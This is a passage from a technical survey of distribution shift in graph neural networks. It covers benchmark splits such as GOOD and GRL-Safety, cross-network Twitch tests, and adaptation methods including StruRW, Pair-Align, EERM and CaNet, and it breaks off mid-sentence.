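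In *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (January 2026), Damke and Hüllermeier applied the same closeness weights to KDEy, a stronger method that uses the classifier's full probabilities instead of its single best guess. They chose training nodes at random from five graphs and drew test samples of 100 nodes by short random walks or by spreading outwards from a starting node. KDEy with closeness weights had the best average rank for nearly every classifier and type of sample, but the gains were often small. With a GCN and random walks on CoraML, the average error per class was 5.4 percentage points for counting with probabilities, 5.7 for the usual correction, 4.1 for KDEy and 3.7 for KDEy with closeness weights.

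On PubMed, however, counting did better in the same test, with an average error of 5.7 points against 8.7 for the weighted KDEy. Relying only on closeness also made the estimates worse on most graphs, because it can give zero weight to almost every labelled node and leave too few to estimate from. The version with 3.7 points of error therefore gave every labelled node a small minimum weight.

### Constructed splits and real labelling

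Bazhenov and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts are synthetic and that natural ones would be preferable for a particular application. The samplers of Zhu and colleagues and of Damke and Hüllermeier also produce synthetic shifts. Bazhenov and colleagues intend their splits for graphs without dates or labelling records, and the method needs only the links. Yandex Research's *Structural distributional shifts for graph datasets* says that two widely used GNN libraries, DGL and PyG, now include the method.

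Some real shifts resemble these. In the arXiv graph, the older papers used for training have higher PageRank than the later test papers because they have had more time to collect citations. Bazhenov and colleagues always train on dense neighbourhoods, but in the real splits of *Open Graph Benchmark*, the training nodes can have denser or sparser neighbourhoods than the test nodes.

Later studies have used modified versions of such splits. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) ranks nodes by degree, trains on the top 60% and tests on the bottom 20%. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) uses the density split but describes the test set as containing the densest neighbourhoods, the reverse of the original. Its results and the original results may therefore not measure the same shift.

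On the Amazon product graph, a GCN lost 2.9% of its accuracy under the PageRank split, which is a constructed popularity shift. Under the more realistic sales-rank split, a GCN lost 17.8% of its accuracy, falling from 92.0% on the validation products to 75.6% on the test products. Sales rank may separate products differently from PageRank, and the sales-rank split also trains on only the top 8% of products, while the PageRank split draws its training nodes from the top half. A company that has labelled only its best-sellers should expect a loss closer to 17.8% than to 2.9%.

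## Can a benchmark separate changed inputs from changed input-label relations?

A benchmark can separate changed inputs (covariate shift) from changed input-label relations (concept shift) when the property that shifts is artificial, but only partly on real graphs. Gui and colleagues designed *GOOD* in 2022 to test each shift separately, on the same graph and with the same property. In one of its tests, a GCN's accuracy on web pages fell from 65.0% to 27.8%, but nearly half of that drop occurred because the split had made the first score unusually high.

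### Covariate splits sort the nodes

The designers first choose a property they believe is irrelevant to the label. For citation graphs, one choice is a paper's degree, because popularity should not determine its subject. They then sort all the nodes by this property and cut the list into groups.

Suppose a graph has 100 papers, half on machine learning and half on operating systems, and degree is unrelated to subject.

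| Group | Papers | Neighbours | Machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 10 or more | 20 |
| ID validation | 10 | 10 or more | 5 |
| ID test | 10 | 10 or more | 5 |
| OOD validation | 20 | 4 to 9 | 10 |
| OOD test | 20 | 1 to 3 | 10 |

Every paper in the out-of-distribution groups has fewer neighbours than any training paper. Half the papers in each group are about machine learning, so the number of neighbours gives no information about a paper's subject before or after the shift.

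### Concept splits tie the property to the label

For a concept split, the designers keep papers of every degree in every group, but select them so that degree correlates with subject at a set rate, which differs between training and test.

Suppose there are 100 papers with many neighbours and 100 with few, and half of each hundred are about machine learning. Go through the papers one at a time. If a machine-learning paper has many neighbours, or an operating-systems paper has few, put it in the training set with probability 90%. Put any other paper there with probability 10%. The rest form the test set. On average this gives:

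| | Many neighbours, machine learning | Many neighbours, operating systems | Few neighbours, machine learning | Few neighbours, operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Test | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Suppose the word "neural" appears in 80% of machine-learning abstracts and 20% of operating-systems abstracts. A model that relies on the word is right 80% of the time in both the training and test sets, while one that relies on degree is right 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. ERM will produce the model that relies on degree, because no combination of the two clues beats degree alone on the training papers.

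The real splits have 40 or 70 subjects, so Gui and colleagues sort the subjects into two sets and apply the rates to those sets. They also divide the training data into several groups with slightly different rates, so that a method can in principle detect that the correlation varies.

In such a split, the relation between degree and subject changes because the selection of nodes depends on the label, even though the definitions of the subjects stay the same. Selection also depended on the label when investigators labelled half of the fraudulent accounts but few of the honest ones.

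The inputs change as well, which Gui and colleagues accept as unavoidable. In the example, 37 of the 100 training papers have both many neighbours and the word "neural", compared with 13 of the 100 test papers. Among papers with both, the share about machine learning falls from 97% in the training set to 31% in the test set.

That second change happens only because the word is an imperfect clue. If "neural" appeared in every machine-learning abstract and no others, the share would be 100% in both sets and only the inputs would differ. Gui and colleagues assume that some part of the input fully determines the label. If that were strictly true, their concept splits would be a form of covariate shift in which a misleading clue comes to point to a different label. In real citation graphs, a paper's words and citations don't fully determine its subject, so a concept split changes both the inputs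 and their relation to the label.

### What ordinary training loses

*GOOD* has five node-level datasets. Its version of Cora is larger than the usual one, with 19,793 papers in 70 subjects. It is split by degree and by the number of recorded words in a paper. WebKB contains 617 university web pages in five classes, split by university. CBAS is a synthetic dataset in which 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. The model must classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the random graph. The experimenters gave each node a colour, which is the property that shifts.

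The table gives a GCN's accuracy after ordinary training. "No shift" means a random split.

| Graph and property | No shift | Covariate, ID | Covariate, OOD | Concept, ID | Concept, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, words | 69.4% | 70.4% | 64.9% | 66.1% | 64.6% |
| Cora, degree | 69.4% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 68.7% | 60.5% |
| arXiv, degree | 73.0% | 77.5% | 58.9% | 75.3% | 63.0% |
| WebKB, university | 47.9% | 38.3% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 27.8% |
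| CBAS, colour | 99.4% | 89.3% | 76.0% | 89.8% | 82.4% |

The losses are smaller when measured from the random split, shown in the no-shift column, than from the ID test. Under the concept split of WebKB, the GCN's accuracy was 37 points lower on the OOD test than on the ID test, but only 20 points lower than on the random split. The other 17 points were a gain on the ID test that came from learning a correlation built into the benchmark. On arXiv by degree, the covariate loss is 18.6 points measured from the ID test and 14.1 measured from the random split, because well-connected papers are easier than average.

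On CBAS, by contrast, the ID-to-OOD difference may understate the accuracy lost to the shift, because both ID scores are about ten points below the no-shift score. Gui and colleagues do not explain why the ID scores are lower.

The random split is also an imperfect reference because it provides more training nodes. On arXiv, it has 101,605, compared with 58,619 in the concept split by degree.

The WebKB results are also imprecise. The concept OOD test has 109 pages, so the standard error is about 4 points even if errors on linked pages are independent. The published standard deviation of 0.8 points measures only the randomness of training. Still, the GCN's 14.3% accuracy on the covariate test is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes, so what it learned from the training universities was little use at another.

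### Choosing when to stop

The OOD scores above depend partly on access to shifted data before the test. During training, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on validation nodes. *GOOD* has both ID and OOD validation nodes, and the OOD scores come from checkpoints chosen on the OOD ones.

In the example with the word "neural", suppose one checkpoint relies on the word and a later one relies on degree. The later checkpoint scores higher on ID validation, 90% to 80%. If degree is unrelated to subject among the OOD validation papers, the later checkpoint scores only 50% there, and the earlier one scores higher.

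Choosing checkpoints by their accuracy on OOD validation nodes improved OOD test scores in 13 of the 14 node-level comparisons, but ten of the 13 gains were under two points. On arXiv by degree, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 58.9% under the covariate split and from 61.8% to 63.0% under the concept split. On WebKB, it rose from 11.6% to 14.3% under the covariate split and from 24.8% to 27.8% under the concept split. Accuracy fell only on CBAS under the covariate split, by 1.6 points, or about one of its 70 test nodes. Choosing checkpoints this way can also lower accuracy on ID nodes. Under WebKB's concept split, the checkpoint that did better on the OOD test scored 62.2% on the ID test, compared with 65.0% for the other checkpoint.

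Depending on the shift, people deploying a model may or may not have labelled shifted nodes for validation. Moderators at arXiv can set aside their newest labelled papers, but a company that has labelled only its best-sellers has no labelled obscure products to validate on. Bazhenov and colleagues assumed in their 2023 experiments that shifted nodes were unavailable during training. For users without such nodes, the lower scores from ID validation are realistic.

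Labels from the shifted distribution, where they are available, may be more useful for training. The OOD validation set for arXiv by degree contains 46,264 labelled papers, two thirds as many as the training set. Training on most of these papers and keeping a few thousand for validation would probably help more than using them all to choose a checkpoint.

### The case for controlled comparison

Bazhenov and colleagues object that covariate and concept shifts rarely occur separately in practice. They add that researchers can properly create a pure shift of either kind only by using synthetic graphs or adding synthetic features to real graphs.

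The experiment is still useful, although the first point limits what its scores can predict. Gui and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks either tested one kind of shift or assigned each dataset to one kind, so a difference between kinds could just be a difference between datasets. When they split the arXiv papers by degree, accuracy fell more under the covariate split than the concept split, by 18.6 points against 12.3. When they split the same papers by year, it fell more under the concept split, by 7.4 points against 1.6. Neither kind of shift is therefore worse in general, which one split per dataset could not have shown.

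The distinction can also affect the choice of remedy. On a set of molecules that *GOOD* splits by size, a method called DIR beat ordinary training by 9 points under concept shift but trailed it by 3 points under covariate shift.

The second objection is harder to answer. Gui and colleagues concede that irrelevant properties are hard to isolate in real data, though they expect this not to affect the benchmark. Publication year is related to subject because some fields grow faster than others. The evidence for degree is more favourable, since the popularity split used by Bazhenov and colleagues barely changed the class shares. CBAS avoids the problem because a node's colour is unrelated to its place in a house except where the experimenters linked the two. The losses on CBAS are therefore the benchmark's cleanest evidence that a GCN can come to depend on an irrelevant feature, although they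 are measured imprecisely because the covariate OOD test has only 70 nodes.

### Current models on the same kinds of split

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* introduced the GRL-Safety benchmark in May 2026 and adapted two of these splits for twelve models. The models are the GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, two methods that use only links, two that first learn from unlabelled graphs, and five graph foundation models, which learn from several graphs before adapting to one.

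Its degree split follows the covariate design, with the top 60% by degree used for training and the bottom 20% for the OOD test. No model was consistently best. Across six graphs, the link-only methods lost most on average, and GraphMAE, which first learns to reconstruct hidden features, lost least, at 6.75 points. Losses depended heavily on the graph. Node2vec, one of the link-only methods, fell from 76.2% to 43.9% on a graph of computer-science publications, while the foundation model GFT lost only 1.4 points on PubMed.

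Foundation models did not prevent the loss of accuracy on arXiv. GFT fell from 75.9% to 58.0%, and OFA, another foundation model, fell from 74.1% to 59.7%. The best OOD accuracy, 64.6%, came from BGRL, which learns by matching two altered views of the same graph. The GCN in *GOOD* had reached 58.9% in 2022, but it was tested on a smaller and less connected group of papers with different text features, so the 5.7-point difference is only a loose measure of progress.

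The time split is harsher than the one in *GOOD*. The models train on arXiv papers up to 2010 and are tested on papers from 2017 onwards, with the years between reserved for validation. (The paper calls this a thirteen-year gap, but only six calendar years separate the two periods.) OFA had the smallest drop, at 9.6 points. Its result should be read with some caution because its pretraining graphs include arXiv itself, so OFA had already processed the later papers unless the experimenters removed them first.

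GRL-Safety has no concept splits for nodes, so it can't show whether these models resist a misleading correlation better than the GCN did in 2022.

### Are low-degree nodes just harder?

One condition in the design of *GOOD* is that the part of the input that determines the label has the same distribution in every group. Grouping papers by degree breaks this condition even if a paper's popularity has no bearing on its subject. Low-degree papers may be harder to classify whatever the model trained on, as nodes with two neighbours were in the block model.

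The arXiv results suggest that this explains much of the loss. The well-connected groups in the covariate split contain 61% of all papers, and the GCN scored 77.5% on them. If the GCN from the random split did equally well on those papers, it must have scored about 66% on the rest to reach its overall accuracy of 73.0%. That difference would account for 11 of the 18.6 lost points without any shift. The OOD test contains the least connected 12% of papers, which are probably even harder.

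*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* allows a more direct check. To test fairness, it trained the same models on each graph's ordinary split and compared their scores on the most and least connected fifths of the test nodes. On Elec-Computers, a graph of products, the GCN scored 86.8% on the most connected fifth and 66.5% on the least connected, although the split did not exclude low-degree products from training.

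Comparing these results with those from the degree split gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses by training on well-connected nodes. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia pages on computer science, and the other two are product graphs.

| Graph and model | Ordinary split, most connected fifth | Ordinary split, least connected fifth | Degree split, least connected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
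| WikiCS, GAT | 84.2% | 73.2% | 72.2% |
| ElePhoto, GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 77.7% | 71.5% |
| Amazon-ratings, GraphSAGE | 44.6% | 51.9% | 44.2% |

On WikiCS, accuracy under ordinary training was 11 points lower on low-degree pages, and leaving those pages out of the training set lowered it by only one more point. On ElePhoto, leaving low-degree nodes out of training lowered accuracy on them by about 6 points, roughly half of the 13.3 points that GraphSAGE lost between the ID and OOD tests of the degree split.

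The usual measure can also miss a loss. On Amazon-ratings, GraphSAGE scored higher on the OOD test than on the ID test, 44.2% against 41.3%, but the OOD test consists of low-degree products, which are easier to classify in this graph. A model trained on the ordinary split got 51.9% of low-degree products right, nearly 8 points more than under the degree split. These comparisons are approximate because the two splits may provide different numbers of training labels. On PubMed, GraphSAGE did about 15 points better on low-degree papers under the degree split than under the ordinary one, which is hard to explain unless the degree split supplied far more labels.

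## What happens on a graph the model has never seen?

A company that has trained a GNN on its users in one country may want to use it in another, where no user has a link to anyone in the training data. The new users have no labelled neighbours for the GNN to draw on, and they may form links differently. In tests of this kind on networks from the streaming platform Twitch, GNNs scored 8 to 24 points lower on new networks than on the ones they had trained on, and some did no better than guessing.

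### Six Twitch networks

The Twitch data contain six friendship networks of streamers, one per language. The features include the games a user plays, and the task is to predict whether the user streams mature content. The usual score is ROC-AUC, the share of pairs of users from opposite classes that the model ranks correctly, so random guessing gives 50%.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues trained on half the users in the German, Portuguese and Russian networks. They tested on other users from those networks, then on each of the remaining three networks.

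| Model | Training networks | Spanish | French | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.4% | 66.1% | 52.6% | 63.2% |
| GAT | 75.8% | 65.7% | 52.0% | 61.9% |
| CaNet (GCN version) | 75.1% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 64.2% |

CaNet, which had recovered more than ten points on late arXiv papers, gained only one or two here.

In *GOOD*, the GCN's score fell from 70.7% to 49.0% under the covariate split by language. With 6,297 test users, the standard error is at least 0.7 points, so 49.0% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The six networks have 9,498 German, 7,126 English, 6,551 French, 4,648 Spanish, 4,385 Russian and 1,912 Portuguese users. The test users must come from the Russian and Portuguese networks, the only combination that adds up to 6,297, and the validation group of 6,551 must be the French network. That leaves the German, English and Spanish networks for training. Wu and colleagues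 trained on three networks, including both of the ones *GOOD* uses for testing.

The two studies also score new networks differently. *GOOD* reports one ROC-AUC for both test networks together, so many of the pairs it compares consist of a Russian and a Portuguese user, which can change the score a lot. Suppose two networks have 100 users each, and 80 stream mature content in the first but only 20 in the second. A model that can't tell users apart within either network has an ROC-AUC of 80% if it gives everyone in the first a higher score, and 20% if it gives everyone in the second a higher score. A pooled score near 50% could therefore hide some ability to rank users within each network.

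Pooling can also inflate the ID score. Both studies report a single ID score for three networks, and a GNN can raise it just by recognising which network a user belongs to, which doesn't help when all the test users are French. Some of the drop from 75.4% to 52.6% may therefore come from losing this advantage, and separate scores for the German, Portuguese and Russian users would show how much. Neither study tested a model without links, so the results also don't show whether the features or the friendships failed to transfer.

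*GOOD*'s concept split of the same data ties language to the label among users of all six networks, so it does not test the model on new networks. The GCN scored 80.3% on the ID test and 57.3% on the OOD test. The OOD score drops to 48.6% if the stopping point for training is chosen using ID validation users, which is the largest effect of that choice in any of the benchmark's node-level tests.

### When linked classes mix differently

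Two graphs can have the same classes in the same proportions, with the same features in each class, and still need different prediction rules. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, call the cause conditional structure shift:

P_S(A | Y) ≠ P_T(A | Y)

Here A is the pattern of links, Y the labels, S the source graph that supplies the training labels, and T the target graph where the model will be used.

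Their main case is the particle-sorting task at the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose each particle is linked to its three nearest neighbours. When there are many other collisions, 40% of a main-collision particle's neighbours also come from the main collision, compared with 10% for other particles (these numbers are invented). When there are few other collisions, the figures are 80% and 30%. Now take a particle with one neighbour from the main collision and two from other collisions. If both origins were equally likely beforehand, it would have a 64% chance of coming from the main collision in the first case and an 18% chance in the second. A model that always gives particles with this neighbourhood the same label will therefore be wrong more than half the time in one of the two cases.

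Liu and colleagues prove a stronger result with a two-class random graph. Some nodes have a feature that reveals their class, others have a blank one, and the task is to classify the blank ones. With 1,000 nodes per class, one version of their example gives these average numbers of neighbours:

| Graph and class | Neighbours in class A | Neighbours in class B |
|---|---|---|
| Source, class A | 100 | 100 |
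| Source, class B | 100 | 50 |
| Target, class A | 150 | 100 |
| Target, class B | 100 | 100 |

A node with 100 neighbours in each class belongs to class A in the source graph and class B in the target graph. A common remedy for distribution shift is to train the GNN to produce the same distribution of node descriptions in both graphs. With this remedy, a one-layer GNN that processes both graphs in the same way still has an error rate of at least 25% on the target. A GNN that can process the two graphs differently can bring the error rate towards zero as the graphs grow.

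### Reweighting the source graph

StruRW, the method that Liu and colleagues built on this result, changes the source graph during training so that its neighbourhoods resemble those of the target. It works as follows:

1. Train a GNN on the source graph for a while in the ordinary way.
2. Use it to guess the labels of the target nodes.
3. For each pair of classes i and j, calculate the link rate Bᵢⱼ in both graphs, meaning the number of links between the two classes divided by the product of their sizes.
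4. In the source graph, multiply each message from a class-j node to a class-i node by (1 − λ) + λ · Bᵢⱼ(target)/Bᵢⱼ(source).
5. Continue training with these weights, and repeat steps 2 to 4 at regular intervals.

The setting λ controls how far to trust the guesses. At prediction time, the GNN reads the target graph without any weights.

Suppose both graphs contain equal numbers of machine-learning and operating-systems papers, and every paper has ten neighbours. In the source graph, eight neighbours share the paper's subject, but in the target graph only six do. With λ = 1, messages within a subject get a weight of 6/8 = 0.75 and messages between subjects get a weight of 4/2 = 2. The eight neighbours from the same subject then count as six and the other two count as four, as in the target graph.

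StruRW works well on graphs that fit its assumptions. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues generated three-class graphs with a homophily of about 0.38 in the source and 0.83 in the target. Ordinary training reached 36.5% accuracy on the target, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The best method without reweighting reached 67.5%, and StruRW reached 85.2%.

The gains on real data were mostly small. When the GCN trained on citations from the ACM library and was tested on the DBLP database, StruRW raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.2%. In the opposite direction, accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 65.1%. Liu and colleagues state that StruRW improved on its counterpart for every dataset, but in their results accuracy fell from 49.5% to 48.8% for a GCN trained on arXiv papers from 2011 to 2014. On the particle task, StruRW added 0.7 to 1.5 points when the number of other collisions changed.

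### Pair-Align

The successor, Pair-Align, corrects two weaknesses in StruRW. StruRW takes the guessed labels at face value, and its weights ignore changes in class shares.

Class shares can change a neighbourhood even when the link rates stay the same. Suppose two papers on the same subject link with probability 0.8% and two papers on different subjects with probability 0.2%. In a source graph with 1,000 papers on each subject, an operating-systems paper has on average eight neighbours from its own subject and two from machine learning. In a target graph with 1,600 machine-learning papers and 400 operating-systems papers, it has 3.2 of each. StruRW gives every message a weight of 1, because no link rate has changed. Pair-Align instead uses

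γᵢⱼ = (share of class j among neighbours of class i in the target) / (the same share in the source)

For an operating-systems paper, this gives messages from machine-learning papers a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and messages from its own subject a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The two subjects then count equally, as they do in the target.

The target's true shares are unknown, so Liu and colleagues estimate them with the kind of correction a pollster would use to estimate support for a party:

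1. Guess the classes at both ends of every link, using the GNN's probabilities.
2. On the source graph, where the labels are known, record how often each true pair of classes looks like each other pair.
3. Count the guessed pairs in the target, and find the mix of true pairs that best explains those counts.
4. Calculate γ from that mix and apply it to the source graph's links.
5. Estimate the target's class shares in the same way, and give more weight in the training error to classes that are more common in the target.
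6. Continue training, and update both sets of weights at intervals.

For example, suppose the model correctly labels 90% of the source's same-subject links as same-subject, but also gives that label to 30% of the links between different subjects. If it labels 66% of the target's links as same-subject, the true share s satisfies 0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.66, so s = 60%. StruRW would use the uncorrected 66%.

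### Results across countries and collisions

Liu and colleagues tested Pair-Align on their citation network, split by country into six graphs that include only the citations within each country. The graphs contain 377,000 papers in total. The task is to predict where each paper appeared, and there are 19 main venues.

| Training and test country | Ordinary training | StruRW | Pair-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
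| US to China | 26.9% | 31.6% | 40.1% |
| US to Japan | 37.6% | 37.2% | 47.4% |
| US to Russia | 21.7% | 29.0% | 37.1% |
| US to France | 20.1% | 22.7% | 25.2% |
| China to US | 31.5% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| China to Japan | 22.2% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| China to Russia | 10.9% | 17.9% | 33.3% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the link weights. In the transfer from the US graph to the China graph, link weights alone reached 37.9% and class weights alone reached 27.0%. DANN, which trains the GNN to make nodes from the two graphs indistinguishable, scored 24.2%, below ordinary training.

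These gains are large, but they may not come from correcting the links. Liu and colleagues measure structure shift by comparing the mix of neighbours for each class and averaging the differences, so a change from 80:20 to 60:40 counts as 0.2. In artificial graphs, a shift of about 0.16 did little harm, while a shift of 0.33 left ordinary training at 57.0% accuracy and Pair-Align at 92.0%. Yet the shift from China to Japan is only 0.14, and Pair-Align gained 16 points there, more than on most pairs with a larger shift. The study does not report accuracy for a model trained and tested within one country, so it is unknown how much accuracy is still lost.

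The score for the particle task is F1. The detector identifies the origin of each charged particle, and the GNN uses this information to classify the neutral particles. The first column gives the average number of other collisions in training and in the test.

| Other collisions | Ordinary training | StruRW | Link weights only | Class weights only | Pair-Align (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 55.5 |
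| 30 to 10 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 58.4 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| 50 to 10 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 61.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 30 to 140 | 18.8 | 37.8 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| 140 to 30 | 33.0 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 46.4 | 51.2 |

Link weights alone hurt performance in two of the three cases where the number of other collisions fell. Training data with many other collisions contain few particles from the main collision, so training can give that class too little weight. Class weights address this imbalance, which link weights leave unchanged, and using both was never worse than ordinary training in these tests. When only the type of particle decay changed, the mix of neighbours stayed almost the same and all the methods scored within about two points of one another.

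### What adaptation needs and when it fails

Both methods need the target graph's features and links before training ends. A company entering a new country must therefore wait until a network exists there, then use its old data to retrain the model for that network.

They also need reasonable guesses of the target's labels. Pair-Align's correction, like the pollster's, assumes that the guessing has the same error rates in both graphs. In the earlier example, 60% of the target's links join papers on the same subject, compared with 80% in the source. If the GNN mistakes 60% of the target's other links for same-subject links, instead of 30% as in the source, the estimated share is 78%. The correction turns this into (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%, so the method finds no shift and leaves every weight at 1. Such errors are plausible because message passing makes linked nodes more similar. Pair-Align tries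 to reduce them by improving the weights and the guesses in turn, but this may not work if the first guesses are poor.

The estimates become harder with more classes. Two classes give four ordered pairs to estimate, but the 40 subjects of the arXiv graph give 1,600, many of which occur on few links. Liu and colleagues therefore pull the weights towards 1, much more strongly on arXiv than on the particle data. When they trained on arXiv papers up to 2011 and tested on papers from 2016 to 2018, Pair-Align scored 51.6%, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training, although the measured structure shift was larger than the one between China and Japan.

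It can also be unclear whether differences in links cause the loss of accuracy. The 2023 study measured its largest structure shift between ACM and DBLP and credited StruRW's gain there to correcting that shift. The 2024 study attributes the difference between the same two sources mostly to features, and it added DANN's training to Pair-Align for that test. The two studies divided the data differently and measured shift differently, so comparing their scores can't show which explanation is right.

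The published gains depended on some target labels. Both studies used the labels of 20% of the target nodes to choose the best version of each model, and StruRW also used them to estimate the target's link rates. In the citation data, that 20% is about 12,600 papers for an average country. None of the compared methods trained directly on those labels, though doing so might have helped more than reweighting. Without target labels, the gains are likely to be smaller or less reliable.

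### Do graph foundation models remove the problem?

Graph foundation models are meant to work on many graphs with little or no further training. If they did, the company could use one model in every country without adapting it each time.

The pretrained models that Bazhenov and colleagues tested on *GraphLand* fell far behind the best GNNs. Decision trees with added summaries of each node's neighbourhood were sometimes very strong there.

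One likely reason is that the graphs have different features. The Twitch data in *GraphLand* have 4 features per node, the H&M product categories 35 and the website traffic data 267. The third feature might be a price in one graph and an age in another, so weights learned on one graph are meaningless on the other. Graphs with text descriptions avoid this problem because a language model can turn any description into the same kind of vector. Bazhenov and colleagues note that developers have often tested foundation models only on graphs with text, mostly citation networks.

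Models for tabular data have begun to handle arbitrary numerical and categorical features, and Bazhenov and colleagues suggest that graph models could borrow their methods. Most of the models tested on *GraphLand* were not designed for such features, so their poor results are stronger evidence against those models than against the general idea of using a model on graphs it has never seen.

Even if a model could read features the same way on every graph, the links would still shift. In the GRL-Safety tests on the arXiv graph, which has text, two foundation models lost 14 and 18 points when they moved from well-connected papers to poorly connected ones. In the two-class example, a node with 100 neighbours in each class has a different label in each graph, so pretraining cannot teach a model to label it correctly in both from those counts alone. The model would also need information about the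 target graph, such as a few of its labels or the neighbourhoods of its other nodes. In this example, those neighbourhoods are enough to tell the two graphs apart, because nodes in the other class have 150 neighbours in class A and 100 in class B in the target graph, but 100 and 50 in the source graph.

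## Do methods designed for shift beat ordinary training?

Methods designed for shift usually don't beat ordinary training by much in tests run by people who did not invent them. Inventors report larger gains, including one of 13 points on the latest arXiv papers. Methods such as Pair-Align adapt a model to a target graph that is already available. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from generalisation, in which the model must handle a shift that nobody could observe during training. Most methods designed for shift attempt generalisation.

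### EERM creates environments by editing links

Wu and colleagues introduced Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM) in 2022. It trains a GNN on several altered copies of one graph, so that the error is low and about the same on every copy. A component called an editor makes each copy by adding and deleting links, while the features and labels stay the same. Training works as follows:

1. For each node, every editor draws a fixed number of other nodes, using probabilities that training can adjust. It deletes the link to each of them if there is one, and adds a link if there is none.
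2. The GNN predicts the training labels on all K edited graphs, which gives K average errors, L₁ to L_K.
3. The editors adjust their probabilities to make these errors differ more. A link either exists or doesn't, so the usual small adjustments are impossible. EERM instead uses REINFORCE, a technique that makes edits more likely if they led to a good result, here a high variance.
4. After several rounds of editing, the GNN adjusts its weights once, and the process repeats.

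The two sides have these objectives:

editors: maximise Var(L₁, …, L_K)

GNN: minimise Var(L₁, …, L_K) + (β/K) · Σ Lₖ

The setting β is the weight given to the average error. With β = 1, a GNN with errors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three edited graphs has a mean error of 0.5 and a variance of 0.06, for a total of 0.56. A GNN with an error of 0.52 on all three graphs has a total of 0.52, so it scores better under EERM despite its higher average error.

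Wu and colleagues justify the variance term with their example of venue and citation index, stating that only the stable weights (1 for venue, 0 for citation index) minimise the variance of the error across environments. But a model that predicts zero for every paper has the same error in every environment, so it minimises the variance too, and the average term is needed to rule it out. The average term also brings back some reliance on the citation index. In the version without links, with s = 1 and normally distributed offsets, ERM gives the citation index a weight of 0.33, while the combined objective gives it 0.30 if β = 1 and 0.12 if β = 0.01.

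### EERM's results and a rerun

Wu and colleagues trained models on arXiv papers from before 2011 and tested them on later ones. GPRGNN is a GNN that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

| GNN and training | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ordinary | 42.1% | 39.9% | 36.7% |
| GraphSAGE, EERM | 41.6% | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 47.3% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
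| GPRGNN, EERM | 49.9% | 48.6% | 44.9% |

EERM also did better on most of the paper's other datasets, but some of those gains are hard to distinguish from noise. On Facebook networks from different universities, the task had two classes and every score was between 50% and 57%. The largest gain there was from 50.2% to 53.8%, and both scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points across runs.

In *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on four of the datasets with seven GNNs. Ordinary training scored higher than EERM in 18 of the 28 comparisons. It scored higher with all seven GNNs on a version of Cora with artificial features, while EERM scored higher with five of the seven on Twitch.

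On arXiv, EERM ran out of memory with all seven GNNs. Each editor has an adjustable number for every pair of nodes, and the full arXiv graph has 28.7 billion ordered pairs. At four bytes each, these numbers would take about 115 GB per editor.

### Edited links can break a stable relation

EERM treats a relation as reliable if it holds after the edits. This makes sense if the real shift also changes only the links. In the citation example, however, the shift is an offset in a feature, which no link editor can reproduce. The edits can also break the stable relation. If an editor replaces a paper's neighbours, their average venue score changes but the paper's label does not, so venue looks unreliable too.

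CBAS is an extreme case. Each node's label is its place in a house-shaped group, and the shift is in node colour. EERM can destroy a house by deleting one link, yet it keeps the old labels, and it never changes the colours. This is probably why EERM scored only 52.9% on the covariate split of CBAS in the tests by Gui and colleagues, compared with 76.0% for ordinary training.

Tian and colleagues address part of the problem with GLIDER, which alters features before it edits links. It splits each node's features into a part that should carry the meaning and a part that should vary between environments, then replaces the second part with random values. But the training objective for this step only requires the model to rebuild the features and make the altered ones look realistic. It doesn't use the labels, so nothing ensures that the first part contains the information that determines them.

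### CaNet estimates hidden environments

Wu, Nie and colleagues took a different approach in CaNet (2024), based on their account of the environment as a common cause of ego-graph and label. An ordinary model learns to predict a label Y from an observed ego-graph G. If e is the environment, this prediction is

p(Y | G) = Σₑ p(Y | G, e) · p(e | G)

The last factor creates the problem, because the ego-graph gives away which environment a node probably came from. CaNet aims for the prediction that would apply if someone had set the ego-graph by hand, written do(G). The derivation has three steps:

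p(Y | do(G)) = Σₑ p(Y | do(G), e) · p(e | do(G))

= Σₑ p(Y | G, e) · p(e | do(G))

= Σₑ p(Y | G, e) · p₀(e)

The first line splits the probability by environment. The second holds because, once the environment is known, setting the ego-graph and observing it lead to the same prediction. The third holds because setting someone's friends by hand does not change which network the person belongs to. The term p₀(e) is the prior probability of each environment.

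In the basketball example, a model trained on both networks predicted a 53% chance of liking basketball for users with mostly young friends and 24% for everyone else. The adjusted prediction is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for all users, so friends' age no longer affects it. On LinkedIn, where the true figure is 20%, this is too high. For the 80% of LinkedIn users without mostly young friends, it is further off than the ordinary prediction of 24%, because the ordinary model correctly used their friends' age as evidence that they were on LinkedIn.

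The environments are unknown, so CaNet trains an estimator q(e | G) to guess them. For any such estimator,

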